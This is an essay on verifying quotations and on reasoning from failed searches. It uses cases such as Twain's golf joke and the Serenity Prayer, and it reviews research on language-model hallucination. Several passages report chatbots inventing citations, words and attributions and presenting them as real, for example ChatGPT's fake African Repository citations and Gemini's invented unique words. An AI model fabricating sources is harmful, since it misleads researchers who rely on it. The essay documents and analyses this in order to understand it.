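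A quotation can be credited to a famous person on little evidence, as "Golf is a good walk spoiled" was to Mark Twain. Twain died in 1910, and the earliest known attribution to him is in the *Saturday Evening Post* of August 28, 1948. That article says Twain "once crustily called" golf a good walk spoiled, but doesn't say where or when. Reference books had cited only a *Reader's Digest* reprint before O'Toole (2012) found the original article, as reported in *Adage: Golf is a good walk spoiled*.

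The joke is much older. Reference books dated it to 1913 until January 2010, when O'Toole reported a 1903 version in *Quote: to play golf is to spoil an otherwise enjoyable walk*. It came from a book about lawn tennis, whose writer credited some fellow players called the Allens. In 2022 a post by Pete Morris prompted O'Toole to search the archives again, and O'Toole (2022), in *A good walk spoiled*, cited an Irish newspaper of April 1901. In March 2024 Shapiro found a Sydney paper of July 1899 in which Sam Loates, a jockey, gave the line as his opinion of golf. Within hours O'Toole (2024), in *Earlier Citation for "Golf" Quotation*, reported an earlier example from a London column of December 29, 1897. The columnist wrote that a certain golfing lawyer did not regard the game as a "good walk spoiled", again in quotation marks. O'Toole took the marks to mean that the saying was already in circulation,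 and left its creator anonymous.

These finds changed the case against Twain. Shapiro had once told Visual Thesaurus that the earliest citation in the newspaper databases was later than Twain's time, but Twain was alive and writing in 1897, so the dates no longer exclude him. The case now rests on who got the credit. Nobody is known to have credited Twain in his lifetime or for 38 years after his death, while other people were credited from 1899 onwards. That is still a good case, and a better one than the original, because it doesn't depend on the date of the earliest citation.

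In 1924 the Earl of Birkenhead wrote that Gladstone "is reported to have" made the remark after being forced to play. Seybold (2017), in *Golf is a good walk spoiled*, considers this attribution no more credible than the one to Twain, since American newspapers had treated the joke as old more than ten years earlier.

A famous name is therefore weaker evidence than an obscure one. People would have attached Twain's name to a good golf joke whether or not he made it, so the attribution is little evidence that he did. A writer gains little by crediting the Allens, so one who does probably heard them say it, though they may have been repeating it. Shapiro advises assuming that any Twain quotation is apocryphal, because "you won't be wrong very often". That seems right as a starting assumption but not as a conclusion, since Twain did write many quotable things.

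### What kind of record stands behind the words

The best evidence is a text in the author's own hand, a work the author published, or a recording. It establishes who produced the words and what they were, but not that the words were new. In 1913 Theodore Roosevelt wrote in *Outlook* magazine of the "lunatic fringe" at an exhibition of modern art, and Shapiro's book gave that as the source of the phrase. Shapiro later found it in magazines and newspapers of the 1870s, as a joking name for hair cut to hang over the forehead. Roosevelt did write the sentence, and he may have been the first to apply the phrase to people.

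A report made at the time comes next, such as the newspaper accounts of Gladstone's speech. Wikiquote's quotability guideline accepts such reports as suitable evidence for attributing a remark. Reporters can mishear, so several accounts are better than one, as long as the newspapers did not copy one another.

Later recollection is weaker evidence, though how much weaker varies widely. John Burgon, the student who asked Routh for advice, dated the conversation to November 29, 1847 but first described it in print in 1871. O'Toole notes that the long delay makes the report less reliable. But Burgon was present, and another writer had credited Routh with similar advice in 1861. Routh probably said something of the sort, but it is unclear whether he said "references" or "quotations".

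A quotation reported sooner isn't necessarily more reliable. In 2012 President Obama quoted Abraham Lincoln as saying he had been driven to his knees by the conviction that he had nowhere else to go. The source is the journalist Noah Brooks, writing in July 1865, three months after Lincoln's death. Cornelius (2012), in *Did Abraham Lincoln Actually Say That Obama Quote?*, points out that Brooks gave no date for the remark and didn't make clear whether he had heard it himself. Brooks was also writing during an argument over whether Lincoln had been an orthodox Christian, and his stories grew more elaborate over the decades. In his surviving words, Lincoln mentions knees only in jokes, but this is suggestive at most, because people don't always pray in the words they use in speeches.

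The historians Don and Virginia Fehrenbacher gave the remark a D in *Recollected Words of Abraham Lincoln*, their collection of what people later said they had heard him say. According to a reply in Rosenthal's 2012 forum thread, also titled *Recollected Words of Abraham Lincoln*, their scale runs from A (most likely authentic) to E (probably not authentic), and the grades are judgements that other historians would sometimes dispute. Even so, a speechwriter can learn more from a D than from "attributed to Lincoln" alone.

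Authors can forget that they wrote something. The novelist Anne Rice once posted a line on Facebook and credited it to Kafka. O'Toole traced it to an introduction that Rice herself wrote for a book of Kafka's stories more than a decade earlier. When O'Toole asked her, Rice looked into it and confirmed that the words were hers, citing a link to O'Toole's own website as evidence.

The weakest evidence is a collection that prints a line and a name with no source. Wikiquote's guideline says that a published collection is strong evidence that a quotation is famous but insufficient evidence of its origin, and that websites giving only a name are even less reliable. Quote Investigator's *Resources* says that nobody should ever use the popular sites BrainyQuote and Goodreads to verify a quotation. Respected books can't settle a quotation's origin either. Shapiro expected to improve on the existing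 information for a few dozen famous quotations and ended up doing so for thousands. For example, *Bartlett's* credited "there's no such thing as a free lunch" to Milton Friedman, who used it as a book title in 1975, but Shapiro found it as the punch line of an economist's joke from 1938. Compilers also borrow from one another, so five collections that agree may all be repeating one unsourced claim.

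Wikiquote, a collection edited by volunteers, has a guideline for sorting a person's quotations by the evidence for who said them. Lines traced to an original speech, book or interview go under "Quotes". Lines that a reputable secondary source reports, but that editors cannot trace to an original, go under "Attributed", where many disputed sayings belong. "Misattributed" is for lines that people widely credit to the person but that editors have traced to someone else or to another work. Popular lines with no adequate source of either kind go on a separate discussion page headed "Unsourced".

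Wikiquote keeps misattributions on purpose. It tells editors who ask whether to remove one "No, please!" and asks them to add any information they have about it. A reader who didn't find the golf joke on Twain's page might think the page was incomplete, but an entry under "Misattributed" lets the reader see that the credit is wrong. Shapiro says in *They didn't say it first* that databases have overturned so many standard credits that a careful quotation book risks becoming one huge "Anonymous" section. The Yale book therefore also lists some lines under the familiar wrong name, with a note giving the facts.

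### What the earliest record leaves open

The earliest known instance of a quotation shows that the words existed by that date. It rules out only people too young to have produced them by then. Shapiro's book credited "You can't be too rich or too thin" to the Duchess of Windsor because a newspaper had done so in 1970. As Shapiro recounts in another *You can quote them* column, further searching turned up a 1969 article that quoted the socialite Babe Paley, and then one from October 1967 that credited "one of the Beautiful People", as reported by a gossip columnist that spring. Both finds were sound, and each changed the attribution, the second to someone unnamed. Shapiro had not located the gossip column.

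Spoken words are harder to trace, because they can spread widely before anyone prints them. The Serenity Prayer begins, in its best-known form, "God grant me the serenity to accept the things I cannot change". Niebuhr's daughter, Elisabeth Sifton, wrote that he composed it for a church service in 1943. Shapiro found eight printings from January 1936 to April 1942, none of which mentioned Niebuhr. In *Who wrote the Serenity Prayer?* (2008), Shapiro argued that Niebuhr might have drawn unconsciously on someone else's words, but conceded that Niebuhr could also have composed the prayer earlier than he remembered.

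The concession turned out to be right. In 2009 Stephen Goranson, of Duke University's library, found a 1937 student newsletter that attributed the prayer to Niebuhr, which moved Shapiro to 80 percent. Shapiro later found the prayer in a March 1933 article by Winnifred Wygal, a YWCA official who had studied with Niebuhr. The article discussed Niebuhr but didn't connect him with the prayer. Wygal did credit him in a 1940 book. Finally, her diary for October 31, 1932 has "R.N. says that", followed by a sentence about faith and then one about a man with "the serenity to accept what he cannot help" and enough courage to make the needed changes.

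In *How I discovered I was wrong* (Religion News Service, 2014), Shapiro says that the diary entry settles the question. The entry alone is not quite conclusive, because the initials introduce the sentence about faith, the serenity sentence follows in separate quotation marks, and the part of the prayer about wisdom is missing. But Wygal also credited Niebuhr in 1940, and no rival claimant appeared until years later. Together, this evidence makes Niebuhr's authorship very probable.

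The 2008 argument relied on a daughter's mistaken date and on eight printed copies of the prayer that did not name its author. The copies were genuine and correctly dated, but people who pick up a prayer by ear have little reason to print its author's name. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Who wrote the Serenity Prayer?* quotes Shapiro's more general lesson that, because libraries and companies keep scanning new material, a later search may undo a case that looked compelling a year earlier. Shapiro found Wygal through a scanned California newspaper that had quoted the prayer from her article. But the evidence in the diary was found by a Harvard library staff member, who skimmed fourteen volumes of it at Shapiro's request.

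## When a failed search shows that something does not exist

Someone who searches for a saying and doesn't find it may write "I found no record of it", "there is no record of it" or "nobody ever said it". "I found no record" describes one search. "There is no record" is a claim about every book, newspaper and archive, including the ones nobody has opened, and "nobody ever said it" also covers conversations that left no trace.

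In *All the “Quotes” Churchill Never Said*, Richard Langworth, who edits a book of Churchill's quotations, distinguishes between failing to find a source for a story and concluding that the story is false. Churchill supposedly pulled down his eyeshade at bedtime, said "damn everybody" and fell asleep. Langworth "cannot track any valid attribution" for this but has "no doubt he did that on occasion".

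One reliable record of a phrase proves that it exists, even if many earlier searches failed. A failed search is seldom as decisive in showing that a phrase does not exist. It is stronger evidence when the search was more likely to find the phrase if it existed.

*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) argues that, contrary to the popular motto, absence of evidence is evidence of absence in most ordinary cases where somebody has looked. If a bear visiting a cabin would probably leave tracks, untouched snow makes a visit less likely. This inference requires only that tracks are more likely with a bear than without one. It fails for someone who never looks outside, because that person sees no tracks either way. It also fails if a friend at the cabin tends to cover up bear tracks. Similarly, the OED's first editors were too prudish to print the quotation for "roger",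 so not finding an obscene phrase in their work is only weak evidence that people didn't use it.

By the same reasoning, an empty search can't count in a claim's favour. Read the Sequences, a collection of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays, discusses the example of Earl Warren. As California's attorney general, Warren told a congressional hearing in February 1942 that the lack of sabotage by Japanese-Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". But if sabotage would have been evidence of a plot, its absence was evidence against one, even if only weakly. People who say a quotation is missing from the archives because somebody suppressed it make a similar mistake, unless they have separate evidence of the suppression.

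### Putting numbers on an empty search

Suppose that, before the search, the probability that an item exists is p. If it does exist, the search has a chance r of finding it. Assume also that there are no false hits, meaning that the search never turns up an item that doesn't exist. The search can then come back empty because the item exists and the search missed it, which has probability p(1 − r), or because the item doesn't exist, which has probability 1 − p. The probability that the item exists after an empty search is the share of these cases in which it was there all along:

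P(exists, given no hit) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

Here are four cases:

| Probability before the search | After no hit, if r = 0.5 | After no hit, if r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.31 |

An example with 1,000 sayings, 900 of them real, shows why the figure is as high as 0.31 even with such a good search. The search finds 855 of the real sayings and misses 45. It finds none of the 100 invented ones, so 45 of the 145 sayings without a hit are real, which is 31%.

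If a Vermonter reported that everyone at home used "had the radish", a starting probability of 0.9 that the phrase exists would be reasonable. Given Shapiro's experience, the starting probability that a line printed under a photograph of Mark Twain is really his should be much lower. Two people who start with different probabilities can therefore run the same search, find nothing and rightly reach different conclusions.

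Downey's *Absence of Evidence* gives a 99% chance that explorers would have found unicorns by now if there were any. With even starting odds, the formula gives a probability of about 0.01 that unicorns exist. If r is 0, the search doesn't change the probability.

A second search helps if it fails for different reasons from the first. If two independent searches each have a 0.5 chance of finding a real item (r = 0.5), both will miss it a quarter of the time. When both fail, the probability that the item exists falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Searching a second website built on the same scans adds very little, because it will miss mostly the same things.

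In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to the view that missing evidence counts only when researchers had strongly expected to find it. Geologists who study the distant past rarely have such expectations, yet they still argue from missing evidence. Brewer argues that this is useful because it directs researchers to related hypotheses they can investigate. This is consistent with the formula, which gives a small r a small effect rather than none. A quotation researcher who finds nothing should likewise ask whether the wording, the date or the collection was wrong.

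The harder problem is that nobody knows r for most searches. It can be estimated by searching for things already known to exist. The University of Kansas' *Researcher talks nonsense to ChatGPT to understand how it processes language* describes a test with 52 English words that have gone out of use, such as "upknocking", the job of waking people before alarm clocks replaced it. ChatGPT defined 36 correctly, took three definitions from foreign words, apparently made up two, and could not recognise the other 11, or 21%. If it also replied "I don't recognise that word" to every invented word, that reply would reduce an even chance that a word was real to about 0.17. Google's answer about the badger is a reason to doubt that language models are so consistent. The researcher also chose the words carefully rather than at random, so the 21% applies only to words of that kind.

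### Why searches miss real phrases

Much of the printed record is searchable only because software has converted pictures of pages into text, and the software makes mistakes. Printers before about 1800 used a long s that looks like an f, so the converted text may contain "juftice" where the page has "justice", and a search for "justice" can miss it. Faded type and words split across two lines cause similar misses.

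The searcher may also have the wrong words. In 2008 a librarian at Monticello, Thomas Jefferson's house, described looking for a supposed election smear. Searches for two phrases from it found nothing in several databases of old newspapers and broadsides. A search for the whole quotation on Google Books found a few later works, but Google would not display their footnotes. Shorter pieces of the quotation gave slightly different results, including a book that the library had in print but of which Google showed only the wrong part. Some pages are also available only by subscription. O'Toole's history of "justice delayed" lacked the 1842 article that Shapiro found in a subscription collection.

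A search of even a very large English collection can miss the source of a quotation translated from another language. People online credit Churchill with "You have enemies? Good." According to Langworth, Quote Investigator traced something similar to a French essay that Victor Hugo wrote in 1845. A search for the English words would not match Hugo's original.

A failed search is even weaker evidence for spoken phrases, because most speech leaves no searchable record. Slang is mainly spoken, and editors may remove it from print. In a language with few digitised books and newspapers, a failed search is not much better than no search, which is one reason Wiktionary accepts a single use as evidence that a word exists in most languages.

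How much an empty search shows also depends on what the searcher is looking for. In beSpacific's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books*, the librarian Kristan describes checking WorldCat, a worldwide library catalogue, when a patron asks for an unfamiliar title. A home-made magazine or a broadcast might well be missing from it. But if a title is "parading as a traditional book" and has no entry, Kristan suspects AI, because libraries catalogue ordinary books thoroughly.

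For the same reason, an empty search can be good evidence against one claim and poor evidence against another. Inlander reported in 2015 that the website Founders Online had over 17,000 of Jefferson's roughly 19,000 letters and documents in searchable form. If a quotation were equally likely to be in any of the 19,000, and the search used its exact wording, r would be about 0.89 for the claim that the quotation is somewhere in those papers. Finding nothing would then lower the probability of that claim from 0.5 to about 0.1. For the claim that Jefferson ever said the words aloud, r might be only 0.1, and finding nothing would lower the probability only from 0.5 to 0.47.

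### When absence can be proved

A search of a closed text, such as a particular edition of a novel, can be practically certain to find any word or phrase in it, because anyone with an accurate copy can search the whole text. If the search finds nothing, the word or phrase almost certainly isn't in the book. The web, the press and the English language are open collections, with no complete copy to search.

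When a reference gives an exact location, a search can show that the record is not there. American Ancestors' *Limitations of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Genealogical Research* describes a patron who asked ChatGPT in 2025 for the record of a Boston marriage in the late 1700s. ChatGPT gave a date and three places to find the record. Staff searched two of the databases, then checked the exact pages ChatGPT had specified in the city's record books, and found no such marriage. This disproves the reference, but the couple may still have married, in Boston or elsewhere.

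Jason Fisher, who studies the works of J. R. R. Tolkien, has tested Google's Gemini with questions about *The Lord of the Rings*. One question was about a passage Fisher had invented, in which "Frodo Brandybuck" tells "Leroy Bolger" that "I have never been taken with jewelry". *Generative AI, Hallucinations, and Tolkien Revisited* (Fisher, 2026) reports that Gemini's answer the year before had treated the passage as real, but that in March 2026 Gemini replied that the novel has no Leroy Bolger and that the line is in neither the books nor Peter Jackson's films.

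This is a clear improvement. heise online's *AI: Fabricated Source Information Burdens Archives and Libraries* (2025) quotes a warning from the Red Cross archives that generative tools "cannot indicate that information does not exist". Gemini's response counts against that warning because it did indicate this. However, the question contained two wrong names, which may have made the fake easier to spot than a made-up line from a real character would have been.

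Fisher then asked for 25 words that occur exactly once in the novel. Showing that a word occurs exactly once requires finding it and searching the whole text to rule out a second occurrence. By Fisher's count, 16 of Gemini's words were not in the novel at all and 7 occurred more than once, though the notes on the individual words add up to 17 and 6. "Withy" was close, because it occurs once in "withy-path" but never alone. Only "hummock" was right, and Gemini gave the wrong context for it. Many of the false entries came with details. For example, "dwarfishly" supposedly described how somebody shut a door.

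Fisher had made the same request in *Can Generative AI help us analyze The Lord of the Rings?* (2024). That time Gemini also got one word right, "whithersoever", and listed "whitherward", which isn't in the book, nine times. More than five thousand words occur only once in the novel, so a program that could count words could have found many correct answers. But each result comes from a single chatbot session, and another session might have gone differently.

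A slightly later test used another novel, Virginia Woolf's *The Waves*. In every edition published in her lifetime, a sentence about a "black tie some detestable Frenchman" obviously lacks a word or phrase. Mendelson, in *AI's solutions to a Virginia Woolf mystery*, asked several AI systems for the missing words in August 2025 and nine in May 2026. In May, Gemini put "imitation" before "detestable" and presented the result as the sentence in the book. Perplexity added an engagement to the Frenchman and linked to a page that has the sentence without it. ChatGPT first said, fairly reasonably, that the published text was incomplete and that "like" was the most natural repair, but a few days later it gave "round the neck of" as Woolf's wording. Only Grok gave a well-supported answer, which it took from Mendelson's website. Mendelson's question was leading, because he asked for the words as though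 they were known, but a system that had consulted the first edition could have replied that the words are missing there.

Even then, the proof would apply only to the printed text. Marguerite Yourcenar, who translated *The Waves* into French, went through it with Woolf in 1937, and her translation fills the gap with "et transformé en". Mendelson infers that Woolf supplied something like "and transformed into". An AI could therefore correctly say that the first edition has no words in the gap, but it would probably be wrong to say that Woolf never had any in mind. The claim should also name the edition, because one version of a Wordsworth Classics edition from 2000 has "for" in the gap and another has "like".

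### Models with the text in front of them

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Fisher's word test with the novel's text supplied to the model. Other experiments suggest that supplying the text would help but might not be enough. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked which were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model averaged 71.2% on a score that penalises both missed omissions and false reports. When the researchers inserted stray lines into poems instead, the three models they tested scored nearly 99.5%.

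Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model relates parts of its input to one another, because a gap contains nothing to attend to. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average. These models are from 2025 or earlier, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes the same weakness in models that check AI-written clinical notes. Unlike a false statement, an omission gives the checking model nothing to cite. An automated search for better instructions produced ones that have the model go through a list of items and check whether each is present, instead of asking it what is missing. For Fisher's task, that would mean running an ordinary text search for each of the 25 words.

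A model also has to judge whether the text it has is complete and covers everything the question asks about. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, give the example of a question about whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The model sees a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the answer is no. If the same titles are the top 20 results of a keyword search, or the complete index of only the main track, the answer is unknown.

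Min and colleagues tested three fairly small models, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 2,500 pairs of such cases. Without special instructions, the models answered no when they should have answered unknown in 37%, 76% and 41% of cases respectively. They less often answered unknown when they should have answered no (22%, 1% and 12%). They did worst on partial lists that weren't labeled as partial, where they had to infer this from the kind of source. Stating the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning improved overall accuracy, but the models still got at most 22% of those unlabeled lists right. Stronger models may do better. The error matters for AI search because a handful of retrieved pages is also an unlabeled partial list, so a proverb's absence from those pages doesn't show that nobody uses it.

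### How to word a denial

To be warranted, a denial that a quotation exists must include what the researcher searched, which forms of the phrase they searched for, and how complete the collection is. Berkes (2010), in *Eternal vigilance is the price of liberty (Spurious Quotation)*, comes close to a model. The entry, on Monticello's website, gives the line and a variant with the halves reversed. It lists the editions and collections of Jefferson's papers that Berkes searched for the phrase "eternal vigilance". A footnote lists eleven further sources for the finding that the earliest known printing is from 1817. The first known attribution to Jefferson came in 1834, eight years after his death. Berkes concludes that "We currently have no evidence to confirm" that Jefferson ever said or wrote the line.

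The word "currently" allows for a later discovery. The entry also traces the saying to a longer statement by John Philpot Curran, whom American newspapers still credited in the early nineteenth century. This is stronger evidence against Jefferson as the source than a failed search alone could be. The entry doesn't give the share of Jefferson's papers that the collections contain, which a reader would need to know to judge the search.

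In *Fake Quotes*, Langworth denies that Churchill said "We butchered the wrong pig" about Germany. He reports that scans of 80 million words by and about Churchill contain no instance of it, with either "butchered" or "slaughtered". Langworth told the Hoover Institution that 20 million of those words are Churchill's own. The other 60 million matter too, because a spoken remark would most likely survive in what other people wrote.

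Some denials don't depend on a search. Churchill supposedly asked in Parliament, around 1960, what Botswana was worth. Langworth replies that Churchill said nothing there after retiring as prime minister in 1955, and that the country took that name only in 1966. Those dates justify a flat denial of the story as told. Langworth is less convincing about the story that Churchill covered the microphone during a 1940 broadcast and added that Britain would fight with beer bottles. One biographer reported it from a clergyman in the studio, but John Colville, who was also present, never heard it. Langworth concludes that the story "must be considered fictitious", but one person can easily miss an aside that another hears. It would be safer to say that one biographer reported the remark and Colville did not confirm it.

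A good answer about the badger sentence in April 2025 might have been: "I searched the web for 'lick a badger twice' and 'lick the same badger twice' and found no use of either before this week. The web leaves out most everyday speech, so it could still be a family or local saying." If the system hadn't searched, it could have said only that it didn't recognise the phrase.

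## What a model's own recall is worth as evidence

On December 10, 2025, Fred Shapiro, who edits the Yale quotation book, told the American Dialect Society's mailing list that the OED has no specific entry for "Promised Land" meaning a refuge for Black Americans. In his post, *"Promised Land" (Refuge for Black Americans, Not in OED)* (Shapiro, 2025), he passed on three citations that ChatGPT had given him when he asked for the earliest evidence. He warned that it could all be hallucination and said he had not tried to verify any of it, but he thought "it looks pretty good". Ben Zimmer, another list member, replied the same day that none of the citations was legitimate, "as a quick Googling confirms".

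All three supposedly came from the *African Repository*, the journal of the American Colonization Society, which promoted the settlement of free Black Americans in Liberia:

| Supposed date | Supposed location | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1825 | Vol. 1, p. 14 | "Liberia opens as a land of promise" |
| 1827 | Vol. 3, a sermon by R. R. Gurley, no page given | "that promised land prepared for the redemption of her scattered children" |
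| 1824 | Vol. 1, p. 196, a settler's letter | "We have reached this land of promise" |

These look like good citations. Each gives the words in context, a year and a volume, and two also give a page. But a reader could find problems in them without checking another source. Volume 1 has two different dates. A volume can run from one year into the next, but then page 14 should have the earlier date, and it has the later one, so at least one of the dates must be wrong. Only the sermon contains "promised land", and it has no page number. The other two have "land of promise", so they would be poor evidence for the phrase even if they were genuine.

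Zimmer checked with a web search. Looking up the cited pages would have been stricter, but Shapiro answered "Lesson learned!" and nobody defended the citations.

Shapiro defended a more limited use of ChatGPT, though he calls AI probably the most deplorable development in society of all time. He finds it somewhat useful for questions such as which important terms Black legal scholars have coined, and treats the answers as "suggestions that I then research in reputable sources". Zimmer asked people not to use language models for this type of research at all, and saw no benefit in posting spurious results except as a cautionary tale. In the same thread, Dave Wilton (2025) reported that in his informal tests ChatGPT attributed invented quotations to sources such as the OED, and the only answer without hallucinations repeated what a couple of blog posts already said.

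Shapiro's rule seems sound, but it works only if he checks suggestions before posting them, and that morning he had posted them first. It also suits some questions better than others. A list of terms gives a researcher things to look up, and a wrong one wastes only a few minutes. A request for the earliest citation is about the worst case, because the answer is made up of exact details, each of which a model can invent, and because calling a citation the earliest means ruling out any before it.

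### Likely text and true text

A model that answers from recall produces text that is likely in that context. A colonisation journal of the 1820s would very probably have described Liberia in biblical language, which makes ChatGPT's sentences believable, but thousands of other sentences would be just as believable. If the training text included page 14 only once, the words printed there might be no more probable than an invention in the same style. A reader who judges a recalled quotation by how well it suits its period is therefore testing for a quality that training also gives to invented quotations.

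Models can invent words in the same way. In *"Actorive"??* (2026), a guest post on the blog Language Log, Matt Rips describes a chatbot that kept using the adjective "actorive" in a discussion of linguistics, as though it were a standard term. Rips could not find it in the OED or on Google. When Rips asked whether it was a real word, the chatbot answered "No — not really" and suggested alternatives such as "agentive". The chatbot's earlier use of the word was not evidence that it was established, and asking directly got a better answer.

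Rips then asked whether the chatbot had coined the word, and it replied that it had formed "actorive" by analogy with words like "causative". A commenter, Jonathan Smith, warned that a model's apparent reflections on its own behaviour are among its less reliable outputs, and Rips agreed. The explanation may be right, since English forms adjectives this way, but it is another piece of likely text rather than a record of what happened inside the model.

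With quotations, the plausible detail is often a name. In *Adventures With AI* (2026), Jon Wiener describes asking Gemini for the source of a sentence about political organising in Minnesota, which he had saved without noting who wrote it. Gemini's first answer was Bruce Springsteen, speaking at a rally in St. Paul. As Wiener rejected each answer, Gemini gave Bernie Sanders, Naomi Klein and Ezra Levin, a leader of the group behind the rally, and later Klein again, at a different event. Most of these answers included an occasion, and the first name was the most famous, much as in Churchillian drift. Gemini's final answer was that the rally had not happened, although Wiener had watched it live.

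Microsoft's Copilot said there was "no record anywhere" of the sentence or anything close to it, but Wiener had copied it from somewhere. Claude said only that it could not find the quotation, and suggested that it might come from a speech or newsletter, or be a paraphrase. Wiener liked that answer best, and it was the only one of the three that the evidence supported.

### Facts that appear only once

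There is a mathematical argument for expecting models to invent details of this kind. It starts from a way of estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a sample contains ten statements about who said what. One statement appears five times, another appears three times, and two appear once each. The Good–Turing estimate, an idea of Alan Turing's that I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the chance that the next statement from the same source will be one the sample lacks:

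chance of an unseen statement ≈ (number of statements that appear exactly once) / (size of the sample)

Two of the ten items drawn appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next one will be new is 2/10, or 20%. If we remove each item in turn and check it against the other nine, only those two are new, so the next item drawn should be new about as often.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) applies this estimate to training data. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in the paper's sense, if the statements it produces with a given probability appear about that often in real text. If 20% of future text will state facts missing from the training data, a calibrated model has to assign roughly 20% of its probability to statements absent from that data. It can't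 distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

Their simplest version of the result holds for at least 99% of training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ s − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here s is the Good–Turing estimate, n is the number of training documents, and miscalibration measures how far the model is from perfect calibration. With only ten documents, the last term is greater than 2, so the formula gives no useful lower bound. With a million documents, 200,000 facts that appear once, and a million possible falsehoods for every fact, a perfectly calibrated model would have a hallucination rate of at least 0.20 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 19%.

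In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They also connected it with a test, closely resembling the judgment of existence claims, that mixes equal numbers of valid statements and random errors. The test counts a statement as accepted if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If a model is calibrated and possible errors far outnumber valid answers, it writes errors at least about twice as often as it misjudges statements on the test. A model that misjudged 10% of the statements would produce errors at least about 20% of the time. By this reasoning, a model that can't tell real quotations from invented ones will also invent some.

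The newest version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), contrasts birthdays with capital cities. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Models rarely get capitals wrong, because every capital appears many times.

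Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction on very simple models that choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film facts, consisting of an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As predicted, the share of invented facts rose from about 0% to about 50% as the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%. But the exact relationship varied a good deal with the model and the data, so the share of facts seen once is not enough to predict an error rate. Miao and Kearns also made models overconfident about some of the training data by repeating as little as 5% of it, which cut hallucination by up to 40%.

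### How far the argument applies to phrases

Kalai and Vempala assume that the training data contain no errors, that documents are independent samples from one source, and that no rule lets a model work out an unseen fact. They also assume, in the simplest case, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The words on a given page of an old journal fit these assumptions fairly well, because a model can't work out what is printed there without having seen it, and few other texts will repeat it.

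The count of rare facts applies poorly to established idioms, because people repeat them. Kalai and Vempala make a similar point about references to books and articles, which usually appear in many places. They see no statistical reason for a model to invent such references, and suggest other causes, such as limited capacity. Their original setting has no questions in it, so it doesn't cover the badger question either. They do mention that a made-up prompt, such as one asking for the names of "The 15 Elves of San Salami", may have no true continuation. That describes the request for the badger idiom's meaning better than the count of rare facts does.

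Misattributions pose another problem for the argument. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that a "fact" in this framework is any statement that the source of the training text can produce. If websites keep crediting the golf joke to Mark Twain, the credit counts as a fact, and a model that repeats it has not hallucinated. Frequent repetition makes a model less likely to invent a different answer, but the repeated answer may still be wrong.

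Kalai and Vempala caution that the title of their 2023 paper should not be read as saying that all models must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never would, because it looks up answers to a fixed set of questions and replies "I don't know" to all others. The results concern models after the first stage of training, which rewards prediction. Later training can reduce hallucination while making models less well calibrated, but common ways of grading models still reward guessing.

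Das and Srivastava show that hallucination depends on how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation, so giving up calibration isn't enough to prevent it. Under the same assumptions about the world, a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, and more training data alone won't fix this. A model that only repeated its training data would avoid hallucinating, but it would be much less useful.

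The bound is also an average over everything a model might write, so it doesn't give the probability that a particular quotation is false. Someone outside the company usually can't count how often a fact appeared in the training data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (November 2026) still uses the result and repeats the condition that the model must be sufficiently well calibrated.

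### Signals that a name is familiar

A model's internal activity contains information about whether it has encountered a name before. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this information in Google's Gemma 2 models with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's activity into many features. They tested the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

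Across all four types, some features were active almost exclusively for known names and others almost exclusively for unknown ones. For example, one feature responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and another to "Turquoise Submarine". The same two features also distinguished *12 Angry Men* from "20 Angry Men".

The researchers then changed the features directly. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could make it refuse to answer about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals. In one example, the model had declined to answer about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, but made up an answer after this change. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1. Still, these experiments show that the features help to cause refusals.

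A model can recognize a name without knowing the answer to a question about it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) cites 2025 work by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic that traced "known answer" features whose misfiring produces hallucinations. When such a feature misfires, it is active even though the model lacks the answer, so the model responds when it should decline.

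Brzezinka's results show how wide the gap can be between recognizing a name and recalling facts about it. He gave four Polish models the names of 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones, and did the same for cities, writers and musicians. Measures of internal activity separated famous from invented names with a score of 0.95 to 1.00. That score is the chance that a randomly chosen famous name looks more familiar than a randomly chosen invented one, so 0.5 would be guesswork. Yet the models, from smallest to largest, gave five correct answers out of five for only 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes. Under a more lenient rule, the smallest model still passed on only 6.

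The models also almost never used the signal. Of 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of them about people who don't exist, two were refusals and one was hedged.

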